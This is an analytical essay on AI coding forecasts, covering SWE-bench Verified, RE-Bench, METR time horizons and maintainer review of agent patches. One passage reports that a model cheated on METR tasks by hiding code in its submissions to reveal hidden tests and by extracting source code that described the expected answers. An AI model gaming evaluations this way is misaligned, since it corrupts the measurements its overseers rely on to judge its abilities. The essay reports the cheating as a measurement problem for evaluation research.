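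The survey's rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, exclude pass@*k* because a software engineer doesn't normally have the hidden tests when fixing a bug. They allow other scaffolding if it gives the agent no unfair advantage over people and the computation costs no more than paying a person to do the task. An agent may therefore write five patches and choose between them using its own tests, if it stays within that budget.

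AI 2027's prediction was about coding agents, so some repeated attempts should arguably count when grading the prediction. An agent that runs the visible tests and revises its patch is doing ordinary engineering. But using the hidden tests to choose among its patches removes the need to judge which one is right.

Best-of-*k* is easier to defend on RE-Bench, where most tasks let an agent measure its progress as it works. Even there, Gemini 3 Pro's average score for a single run would probably have been much lower than its best-of-16 score of 1.13.

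### Why did SWE-bench scores fall short?

According to Epoch AI, some AI Digest respondents expected high scores because they thought reasoning models were well suited to coding tasks. Others pointed out that companies optimise their models for this benchmark, and that Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a new model. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores fell short of the forecasts.

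SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks where the respondents' median forecast was too high. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. The survey first gave 55% as the best SWE-bench score, and AI Digest replaced it with o3's 71.7% several weeks later. The outdated score can't explain why the SWE-bench forecast was too high, because people who started from it would tend to forecast too low.

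Faulty tasks are a more plausible explanation for the slowdown. Epoch AI doubted that they had held scores to about 80%, because its own estimate of the error rate was much lower than OpenAI's. Later models passed many of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, so these tasks didn't strictly cap scores, but they could still have slowed progress. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 96 tasks at the end of 2025. If those included most of the faulty tasks, better programming alone would have raised scores only slowly.

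Epoch AI's own runs support the idea that the remaining tasks were unusually difficult. It had tested many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the 484 tasks it uses had been solved by at least one of them. No model had solved the other 13%, about 63 tasks. To match the survey's 88% on those 484 tasks, a single model would have had to solve every task that any of them had solved, and a few more. These figures don't show whether the unsolved tasks were hard or faulty, and some were probably both. They also depend on the models and scaffolds that Epoch AI used. It significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and later models have scored well above 87% in Anthropic's tests.

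Epoch AI also suggests chance as an explanation. Random variation in a test of 500 tasks is too small to explain the whole gap, since the standard error of an 80.9% score is about 1.8 points and the forecast was 7.1 points too high. The timing of new models could explain more of it. If Anthropic had finished and published Mythos Preview four months earlier, the survey's median would have been six points too low.

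The most plausible account combines these explanations. By late 2025, models had solved most of the straightforward tasks and rarely passed the rest, which were a mix of hard and faulty ones. A model that could pass most of these remaining tasks arrived a few months after the deadline. This is a small forecasting error, and I don't take it as evidence that progress in coding had slowed.

### Forecasts for RE-Bench

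Most RE-Bench forecasts come from the same groups. The AI Digest survey's question also appeared on Metaculus in December 2024 as *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), and the Harvard group asked it in February 2025. A later Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), allows an agent any time budget from 8 to 32 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, and the table gives their personal ranges separately from their fitted curve.

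| Forecast made | Forecaster | Prediction | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey, median | 1.1 at the end of 2025 | | 1.13 |
| From December 2024 | Metaculus, 16 people | 0.93 at the end of 2025 | | 1.13 |
| February 2025 | Harvard group on Metaculus, 10 people | 1.45 at the end of 2025 | 1.20 to 1.65 | 1.13 |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | 0.73 by January 2026 | | 1.13 |
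| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | 1.0 around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic, fitted curve | 1.5 during 2026 | | Undecided; 1.27 in February 2026 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | 1.5 | August 2025 to November 2026 | Undecided |
| April 2025 | Lifland and the company FutureSearch | 1.5 | September 2025 to January 2031 | Undecided |
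| From June 2025 | Metaculus, 13 people | 1.5 on 31 March 2027 | 4 September 2026 to 22 October 2027 | Undecided |

The ranges for Jurkovic, Lifland and FutureSearch are 80% intervals. The Metaculus ranges are again quartiles.

The survey's median of 1.1 was roughly right, but its agreement to within 0.03 with Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 is partly luck, because the comparison depends on which tasks and models Google tested. The survey question covered all seven tasks, while the 1.13 is an average over five. Gemini 3 Pro would have had to average 1.03 on the other two for its seven-task average to be 1.1. Google later reported 1.04 for the same model, which would make the forecast slightly too high. However, Google tested only its own models, and Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have scored higher.

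Pimpale and colleagues were clearly too cautious on RE-Bench. They predicted a score of 0.73, but even the lowest estimate of Gemini 3 Pro's seven-task average is 0.81. The model would need to average about 0.68 on the two missing tasks to reach 1.0 overall. If it could, that milestone arrived about a year earlier than they forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic had suspected in April 2025 that the data behind this forecast made it too conservative. Google's use of 16 attempts per task may also explain part of the gap.

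The Harvard group's forecasts were much too high on both benchmarks, and both outcomes fell below its lower quartile. Some AI Digest respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the maximum. Even some of the survey's strongest forecasters overestimated progress on these benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, staff member Jonas Vollmer came tenth overall, but SWE-bench was his weakest question, and RE-Bench was the weakest for his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo.

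### Has RE-Bench reached 1.5?

The physicist who checked AI 2027's code objected that its simulation used the forecasters' own ranges, which differed greatly from the fitted curve's 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027. Jurkovic's range started in August 2025, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to 2031.

Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions, in which the median waiting time is the geometric mean of the two ends of an 80% interval. Jurkovic's interval runs from 4 to 19 months after April 2025, so his median is √(4 × 19), or just under nine months. That puts his median date at about the end of 2025, before the curve's range begins. Lifland's median date, calculated the same way, is in the autumn of 2026, close to the curve's, though he allowed for a much longer delay. Some of the forecasters' caution was deliberate, because they thought the curve was slightly too fast given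 that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, says that his team roughly agreed with the other forecasters about RE-Bench and disagreed mainly about what would come afterwards.

Based on published scores, Jurkovic's central date was too early, since the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. The 2026 forecast is harder to grade. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in February, still short of 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6 may have come closer, but its score can't be determined from METR's logs, which record only pass or fail.

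Google's results also don't test the forecast exactly. Only three of Google's five tasks were among the five the AI 2027 forecasters used. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted their curve to results with a total of 16 hours per task, while Google allowed 32. Lifland and Jurkovic also required the agent to cost no more than a person.

The scores since their forecast still point to a date near the end of 2026. A logistic curve through the year-end records of 0.61 and 1.13 reaches 1.5 in about October 2026 if its ceiling is 2.0, the centre of their assumed range, and in about February 2027 if its ceiling is 1.67. Two scores from different sets of tasks can't support a precise date, but they give no reason to think the original extrapolation was wildly wrong.

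The median forecast on Metaculus was 31 March 2027 with 13 forecasters and 30 July 2027 with 50, when the quartiles were October 2026 and September 2028. Traders on Manifold have been more confident about a lower target. In *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?*, they gave an 84% chance that an agent would score above 1.27 before 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published score of exactly 1.27 doesn't qualify, because the market's rules require a higher score.

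The two targets also differ in what counts as the best human performance. The score to beat in Manifold's question is 1.27, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best person would average about 1.5. A headline saying AI has beaten the best human expert on RE-Bench could therefore refer to either number.

### Epoch AI's extrapolation to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates benchmark scores to 2030. Its researchers collected scores from leaderboards and company announcements, kept those from models that could plausibly have held the record at the time, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the records for each benchmark. When the report was written, the best SWE-bench Verified score was about 70%. Epoch AI's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, concludes that simple extrapolation suggests existing benchmarks of this kind will be solved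 by 2030.

That deadline was very loose for SWE-bench Verified, whose best score has already reached 95.5%. The result is consistent with the forecast, but we can't learn much from it about how accurate the curve was. A high benchmark score is also only partial evidence for the broader claim that AI will be able to fix issues and write difficult scientific software on its own.

Epoch AI treated a normalized RE-Bench score of 1.5 as 100%, and argued that this choice had little effect because scores were still far below 1.5. On this scale, the record at the end of 2024 was 41%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%, so the choice now matters a great deal. A curve that levels off at 1.5 never reaches it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has already scored 1.60 on one task. Epoch AI published 90% prediction intervals with its curves, but warned that its overall uncertainty was wider.

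### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026. For software engineering, they asked forecasters how quickly METR's time horizon will double. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike a percentage score, it has no built-in maximum, so forecasters don't have to guess how many tasks are broken.

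The answer to the survey question will be the doubling time that best fits METR's results for leading models as of 31 December 2026. In Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and 5% to one longer than seven. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They had underestimated how fast coding agents would improve in the preceding three to five months, after overestimating SWE-bench progress the year before.

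## What do trends in task length say about software work of days or weeks?

Few tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer more than an hour, and RE-Bench covers at most eight hours of work. METR's time horizon, which forecasters predicted in the 2026 survey, can cover longer tasks because it measures ability in hours of human work instead of a percentage. If the pace since 2024 continues, then some time in 2027 agents will have a 50% chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a person a month. But estimates of that pace differ by more than a factor of two, and METR has had very few tasks long enough to check it.

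### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa and colleagues first timed people on a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes 30 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by everyone who succeeded, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

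Each agent then tries each task about eight times. The researchers fit a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. If t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

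An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR initially estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

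When models master the tasks in a collection, METR can add longer ones and keep the same scale. It has already extended the scale downward by writing 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do none of the longer ones. GPT-2 scored two seconds and OpenAI's o3, six years later, scored 110 minutes, a comparison that no single benchmark could have made.

### How fast the horizon doubles

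Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the record horizons against release date. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR got almost the same long-run figure, 196 days, with its revised task collection of January 2026. But the horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months, including those by Kokotajlo and Lifland from early 2026.

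The 89-day doubling time is much less certain than the 207-day one, because it comes from only a couple of years of models and depends on the choice of tasks. METR's old task collection gave 109 days for the same period. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of an early GPT-4 by 35%, which makes growth look faster. METR also had human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high, part of the recent speed-up isn't real. Still, both collections show faster growth after 2024, so I think some acceleration is likely.

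When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found an even faster doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The difference is probably due to time estimates that were too low for the easiest issues. They treated an issue labelled "under 15 minutes" as taking 3.9 minutes, but the four they timed took contractors 33 minutes on average. Their estimate for issues of one to four hours was about right. Underestimating the easy issues shortens the horizons of weak models and barely changes those of strong ones, so the trend looks steeper. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks. A year later, o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes.

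The contractors also knew less about the code than the people who maintain it. On issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A one-week horizon therefore means a week of work for a capable newcomer, which an experienced maintainer might finish in a day or two.

### Why reliable success comes later

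A model with a 50% horizon of two hours needs two doublings to have an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks. That would take about 6 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 8 months if it doubles every four months, and 14 months if it doubles every 207 days.

Anyone who wants the model to succeed more often has to wait longer. Rearranging the curve shows that the task length at which it succeeds with probability p is

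h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% the expression in brackets is 1/4, and at 95% it is 1/19. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is 0.86 and the 95% horizon is about 30 times shorter. The two-hour model then has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 95% horizon of only four. The wait until it reaches eight hours is as follows:

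| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from two hours | Months at 89 days | Months at four months | Months at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 2.0 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 80% | 40 hours | 4.3 | 13 | 17 | 29 |
| 95% | 244 hours | 6.9 | 20 | 28 | 47 |

This assumes that β stays the same as models improve. That was a fair assumption up to early 2025, because the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon.

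The 95% row also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simpler possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon would be about 3 times the 80% horizon and about 14 times the 95% horizon, instead of 30 times. Measured 50% horizons are four to six times the 80% horizons, which doesn't fit this model perfectly, but METR's own curve doesn't fit well at that end either.

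In March, METR (2026) tested how much its choice of curve matters, using Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably smaller than METR's headline figures suggest.

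Nobody has measured time horizons at 99% reliability. According to a January note by METR (2026), measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Such a collection would be very hard to build, given the error rates OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

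### From a horizon to a benchmark score

A benchmark's tasks span a limited range of lengths, so its score follows an S-shaped curve as a steadily doubling time horizon passes through that range.

SWE-bench Verified works as an example because its tasks have time labels. Kwa and colleagues represent the four groups by 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes. To get a score, calculate the probability of success for each length and average the results, weighted by the groups' shares of the tasks (39%, 52%, 8% and 1%). With β at 0.86:

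| 50% horizon | Expected score on Verified | Gain from two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4% | |
| 1 minute | 12% | 8 points |
| 4 minutes | 28% | 16 points |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 23 points |
| 64 minutes | 73% | 23 points |
| 4.3 hours | 89% | 15 points |
| 17 hours | 96% | 7 points |

Each row takes the same time to reach, but the score gains grow and then shrink, so small gains at high scores don't mean that progress has slowed. If all the tasks were equally long, the rise from 10% to 90% would take 7.4 doublings. With SWE-bench Verified's mix of task lengths, it takes about 8.7, so a wider spread of lengths makes a benchmark last longer.

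GPT-4o's estimated horizon on these tasks was six minutes, which corresponds to a score of 34%, close to its actual score of 33.2%. This shows only that the conversion between horizon and score is consistent, because the horizon was estimated from results on the same benchmark.

The same conversion can turn scores into a doubling time. The rise from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 to Mythos Preview's 93.9% in April 2026 takes 6.7 doublings, or one every three months. If the easiest group of tasks really takes 33 minutes, as METR's timings suggest, the rise takes six doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Memorisation and scaffolds affect this comparison too, but these doubling times are close to what METR finds on its own tasks and longer than the 70 days from the 2024 results.

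### Where the measurements give out

METR's task collection is also a benchmark, and it has been running short of tasks that are hard for the strongest models. METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. None of the 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and only 31 were rated at eight hours or more. METR needs some tasks that are too hard for a model, because otherwise the results set no upper limit on its horizon. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

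Measurement problems began with Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The estimate is twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but it is too noisy for Lee to tell whether progress sped up. It also depends heavily on a few tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had published, which include those from RE-Bench, the estimate fell to just over seven hours.

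Errors in the human times also matter more for long tasks. METR calculates that, 80% of the time, a single person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an estimate made without timing anyone is within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones with overstated lengths. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out no reduction or a 60% reduction.

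Cheating made the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. That interval is so wide because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

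Human performance is also an unreliable baseline for long tasks. METR's participants succeeded less than half the time on many of them, partly because METR's payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on. The participants would have a horizon of only about 1.5 hours if they were measured the way agents are. Some commentators have instead defined the horizon as the task length at which people and agents are equally likely to succeed. The LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a calculation for Claude Opus 4.5. The same calculation would give 35.9 minutes if well-paid people did twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. METR's definition avoids this instability because it excludes human failures, but the measured length of a task that most people failed then depends on the minority who finished it.

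METR has looked for other ways to measure long tasks, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each starting from a highly optimised version, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the highest would pay for 22 hours of a person's work. The contest has no maximum score, so this measure is harder to saturate, but it covers a single project and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. A budget version of the same contest was one of the five tasks in METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

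On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that METR has added much longer tasks and that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a work week. The horizon is reportedly still doubling every 3.6 months. I put less weight on these figures than on METR's earlier estimates because they are second-hand and have no error bars.

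### Faster or slower than exponential?

Exponential growth is the simplest way to extend the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, does this for a work week of 40 hours, a work month of 167 and a work year of 2,000, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the three rates lead to these dates:

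| 50% horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days | At four months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week | 1.7 | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Work month | 3.8 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Work year | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the model's reported work-week horizon is correct, that horizon arrived on the four-month schedule. The starting point affects the dates less than the doubling time does. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was seven hours, every date in the four-month column moves by only about three months, whereas a doubling time of 207 days delays the work-year horizon by almost two years.

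An AI that could do everything human experts can would succeed at least half the time at tasks of any length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues accept this argument, but it doesn't show when this would happen. They also expected AI to speed up its own development substantially once horizons reached tens of hours, which is roughly where the best models are now.

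One way to model the bend is to make each doubling quicker than the last. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. With a 5% reduction, they would take 80 months. But the first five doublings take 16 months with the 10% reduction and 18 with the 5% reduction, compared with 20 for steady growth. These differences are too small to detect when a single model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more. METR reports the same sensitivity in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, where changing this one parameter can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

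Early evidence counts against AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve but doesn't rule out a gentler one. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that AI 2027's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had only a little over one hour in February 2026. Even the most generous of METR's alternative curves would leave Opus 4.6 well short of four hours.

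The main argument for a slowdown is that inputs may not keep growing as fast. Computation for training the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that companies can sustain that rate for another five years. The gains since 2024 may also have a one-time cause, because developers began training models heavily on long tasks with verifiable rewards in that period. They can give this training a growing share of their computing budget for a while, but once it takes up much of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Kwa and colleagues still thought it more likely that this training would speed up the trend.

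METR's measurements so far show no slowdown in the growth of task length. This is weak evidence that the growth will continue, because forecasters can't tell from early data where a curve will level off, as the attempts to estimate RE-Bench's ceiling showed.

A future bend in the trend could also come from the tasks rather than the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's does. The exponential trend still holds, because METR's published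 values track the models' underlying ability almost perfectly, even where the horizons in minutes are inaccurate.

Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond 30 hours. Month-long tasks might be barely harder than week-long ones, so that horizons would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability, or so much harder that horizons would stall while models kept improving. METR also has to define a month-long task. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Most projects that really take a person a month involve working with others, but METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained.

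## Do agents do worse when no automatic test can judge the work?

Agents' patches do considerably worse in human review than in automatic tests. Open-source maintainers rejected about six in ten agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, though they also rejected a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged. The evidence for this gap is fairly good for models from 2024 and 2025, but much weaker for current ones. Researchers disagree less about whether the gap exists than about what causes it and whether better training will close it.

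### What the maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a study for which it hired four active open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

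The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch, and it mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, a concession to the agents, which hadn't been told to write any.

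The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treats the other 32% as a sign of variation among reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with accepted patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR's published averages are enough to work through the adjustment. Let A be the average automatic score and M the average share of tasks with an accepted patch. Without the adjustment the gap is 34.9 points, and with it 24.2:

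A − M = 34.9

A − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 23% and A is about 58%. Out of 100 tasks, an average model passed the tests on about 58 and got a patch accepted on about 23. The maintainers would have accepted about 68 of 100 human patches, and 23 is about 33% of 68. The adjusted gap between 58% and 33% is about 24 points.

METR gives this gap a standard error of 2.7 points, which leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% rate for human patches. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse than they are. Neither problem is big enough to eliminate the gap.

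METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The true share of valid patches may be higher, since OpenAI found many overly strict tests in Verified, but correcting for the rate METR found hardly changed the result.

### Why they said no

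The mildest reason for rejecting a patch was poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed the tests but broke something else or didn't properly fix the issue. Better tests could have caught many of these serious failures, so part of the 24 points reflects weak tests rather than work that only a person can judge.

The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more patches accepted, but many of its failures were now only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 had almost as many patches pass the tests as Sonnet 4.5 (61 compared with 63), but was much weaker on quality.

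Fussy reviewers can't explain most of the rejections. METR also counted how often the maintainers judged a patch more than 80% of the way to being ready, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. Even by that standard, the models' scores were only about half of their scores on the automatic tests.

The gap looks even larger when measured as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench Verified tasks when automatic tests grade the work, and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. METR considers the individual horizons unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but is confident that automatic grading overstates them by a lot.

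The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompts and scaffolds could solve many of the quality problems. The study covers only three projects and one scaffold, and its newest model came out in September 2025.

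### Was acceptance falling behind?

Maintainers' acceptance rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. Applying the algebra above to METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends gives growth of about 28 points a year for the automatic score and 18 for acceptance, so maintainers were still accepting more patches from newer models.

The slower growth in acceptance is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The difference of 9.6 points a year has a standard error of 5.5, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The estimate is based on five models, and leaving out GPT-5, the only one that didn't hold the record when it was released, cuts it to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. The results also differ across the three projects. The automatic score grew faster than acceptance by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest, but acceptance grew faster by 12 points a year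 on scikit-learn.

The blog Entropic Thoughts draws a stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year. It finds that a constant predicts the acceptance rates slightly better than a gentle upward slope, with an error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. The data cover too few models to support this conclusion. Failing a test and writing clumsy code also both count as a rejection, so a model can go from failing tests to passing them with clumsy code without any change in its acceptance rate, as Opus 4 largely did.

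At 28 points a year, a gap of 24 points equals about ten months of progress in the automatic score. This conversion is rough but useful, because forecasters have had to guess how many months of progress separate work with automatic feedback from work without it.

### Larger changes

Agents seem to do even worse in an earlier comparison. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study, and took the maintainers 1.3 hours. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed patches for 15 of the issues and judged none ready to merge.

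All 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of fault. Four had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had gaps in the documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a patch, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

The earlier review's result of none out of four could be due to chance. In the later study, maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. At that rate, a sample of four would contain no acceptable patch about one time in seven. The earlier review was also stricter, since it required tests and documentation, and METR had no human patches for comparison. The earlier review therefore can't show that the gap grows with the size of the task.

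### Newer models and written standards

METR does not seem to have repeated either study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is Cognition's FrontierCode, for which project maintainers write the grading criteria. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, call the essential criteria "blockers" because a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails any of them, and such a patch scores zero.

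In one task, the agent has to write a single function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly calls the function for only the first line of a long warning and writes the other lines directly to the error output. The warning looks the same on the screen, but if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero, although a test that compares the printed output would pass it.

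The latest scores come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The evaluation company Vals AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, which is graded by tests alone, Claude Opus 5 solved 98% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 97% of those up to an hour and 90% of those up to four hours. That is about 97% overall.

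The fifty-point difference reflects more than the effect of human standards, because FrontierCode's tasks also need larger changes and many of its blockers are ordinary tests. A fair estimate of that effect would need the number of patches that passed every test and failed only on quality.

Comparing two versions of FrontierCode is a little more informative. On version 1.1, eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and a new emphasis on requirements an agent should work out for itself, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code. On this version, the same eight models scored between 17.7% and 45.5%. Opus 5.5's score was 83% of its earlier one, while Kimi K3's was 40%. Perhaps the models differ a lot in how well they infer unwritten requirements. But the reference solutions also change 89% more lines, so task size could explain some of the spread.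 Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject.

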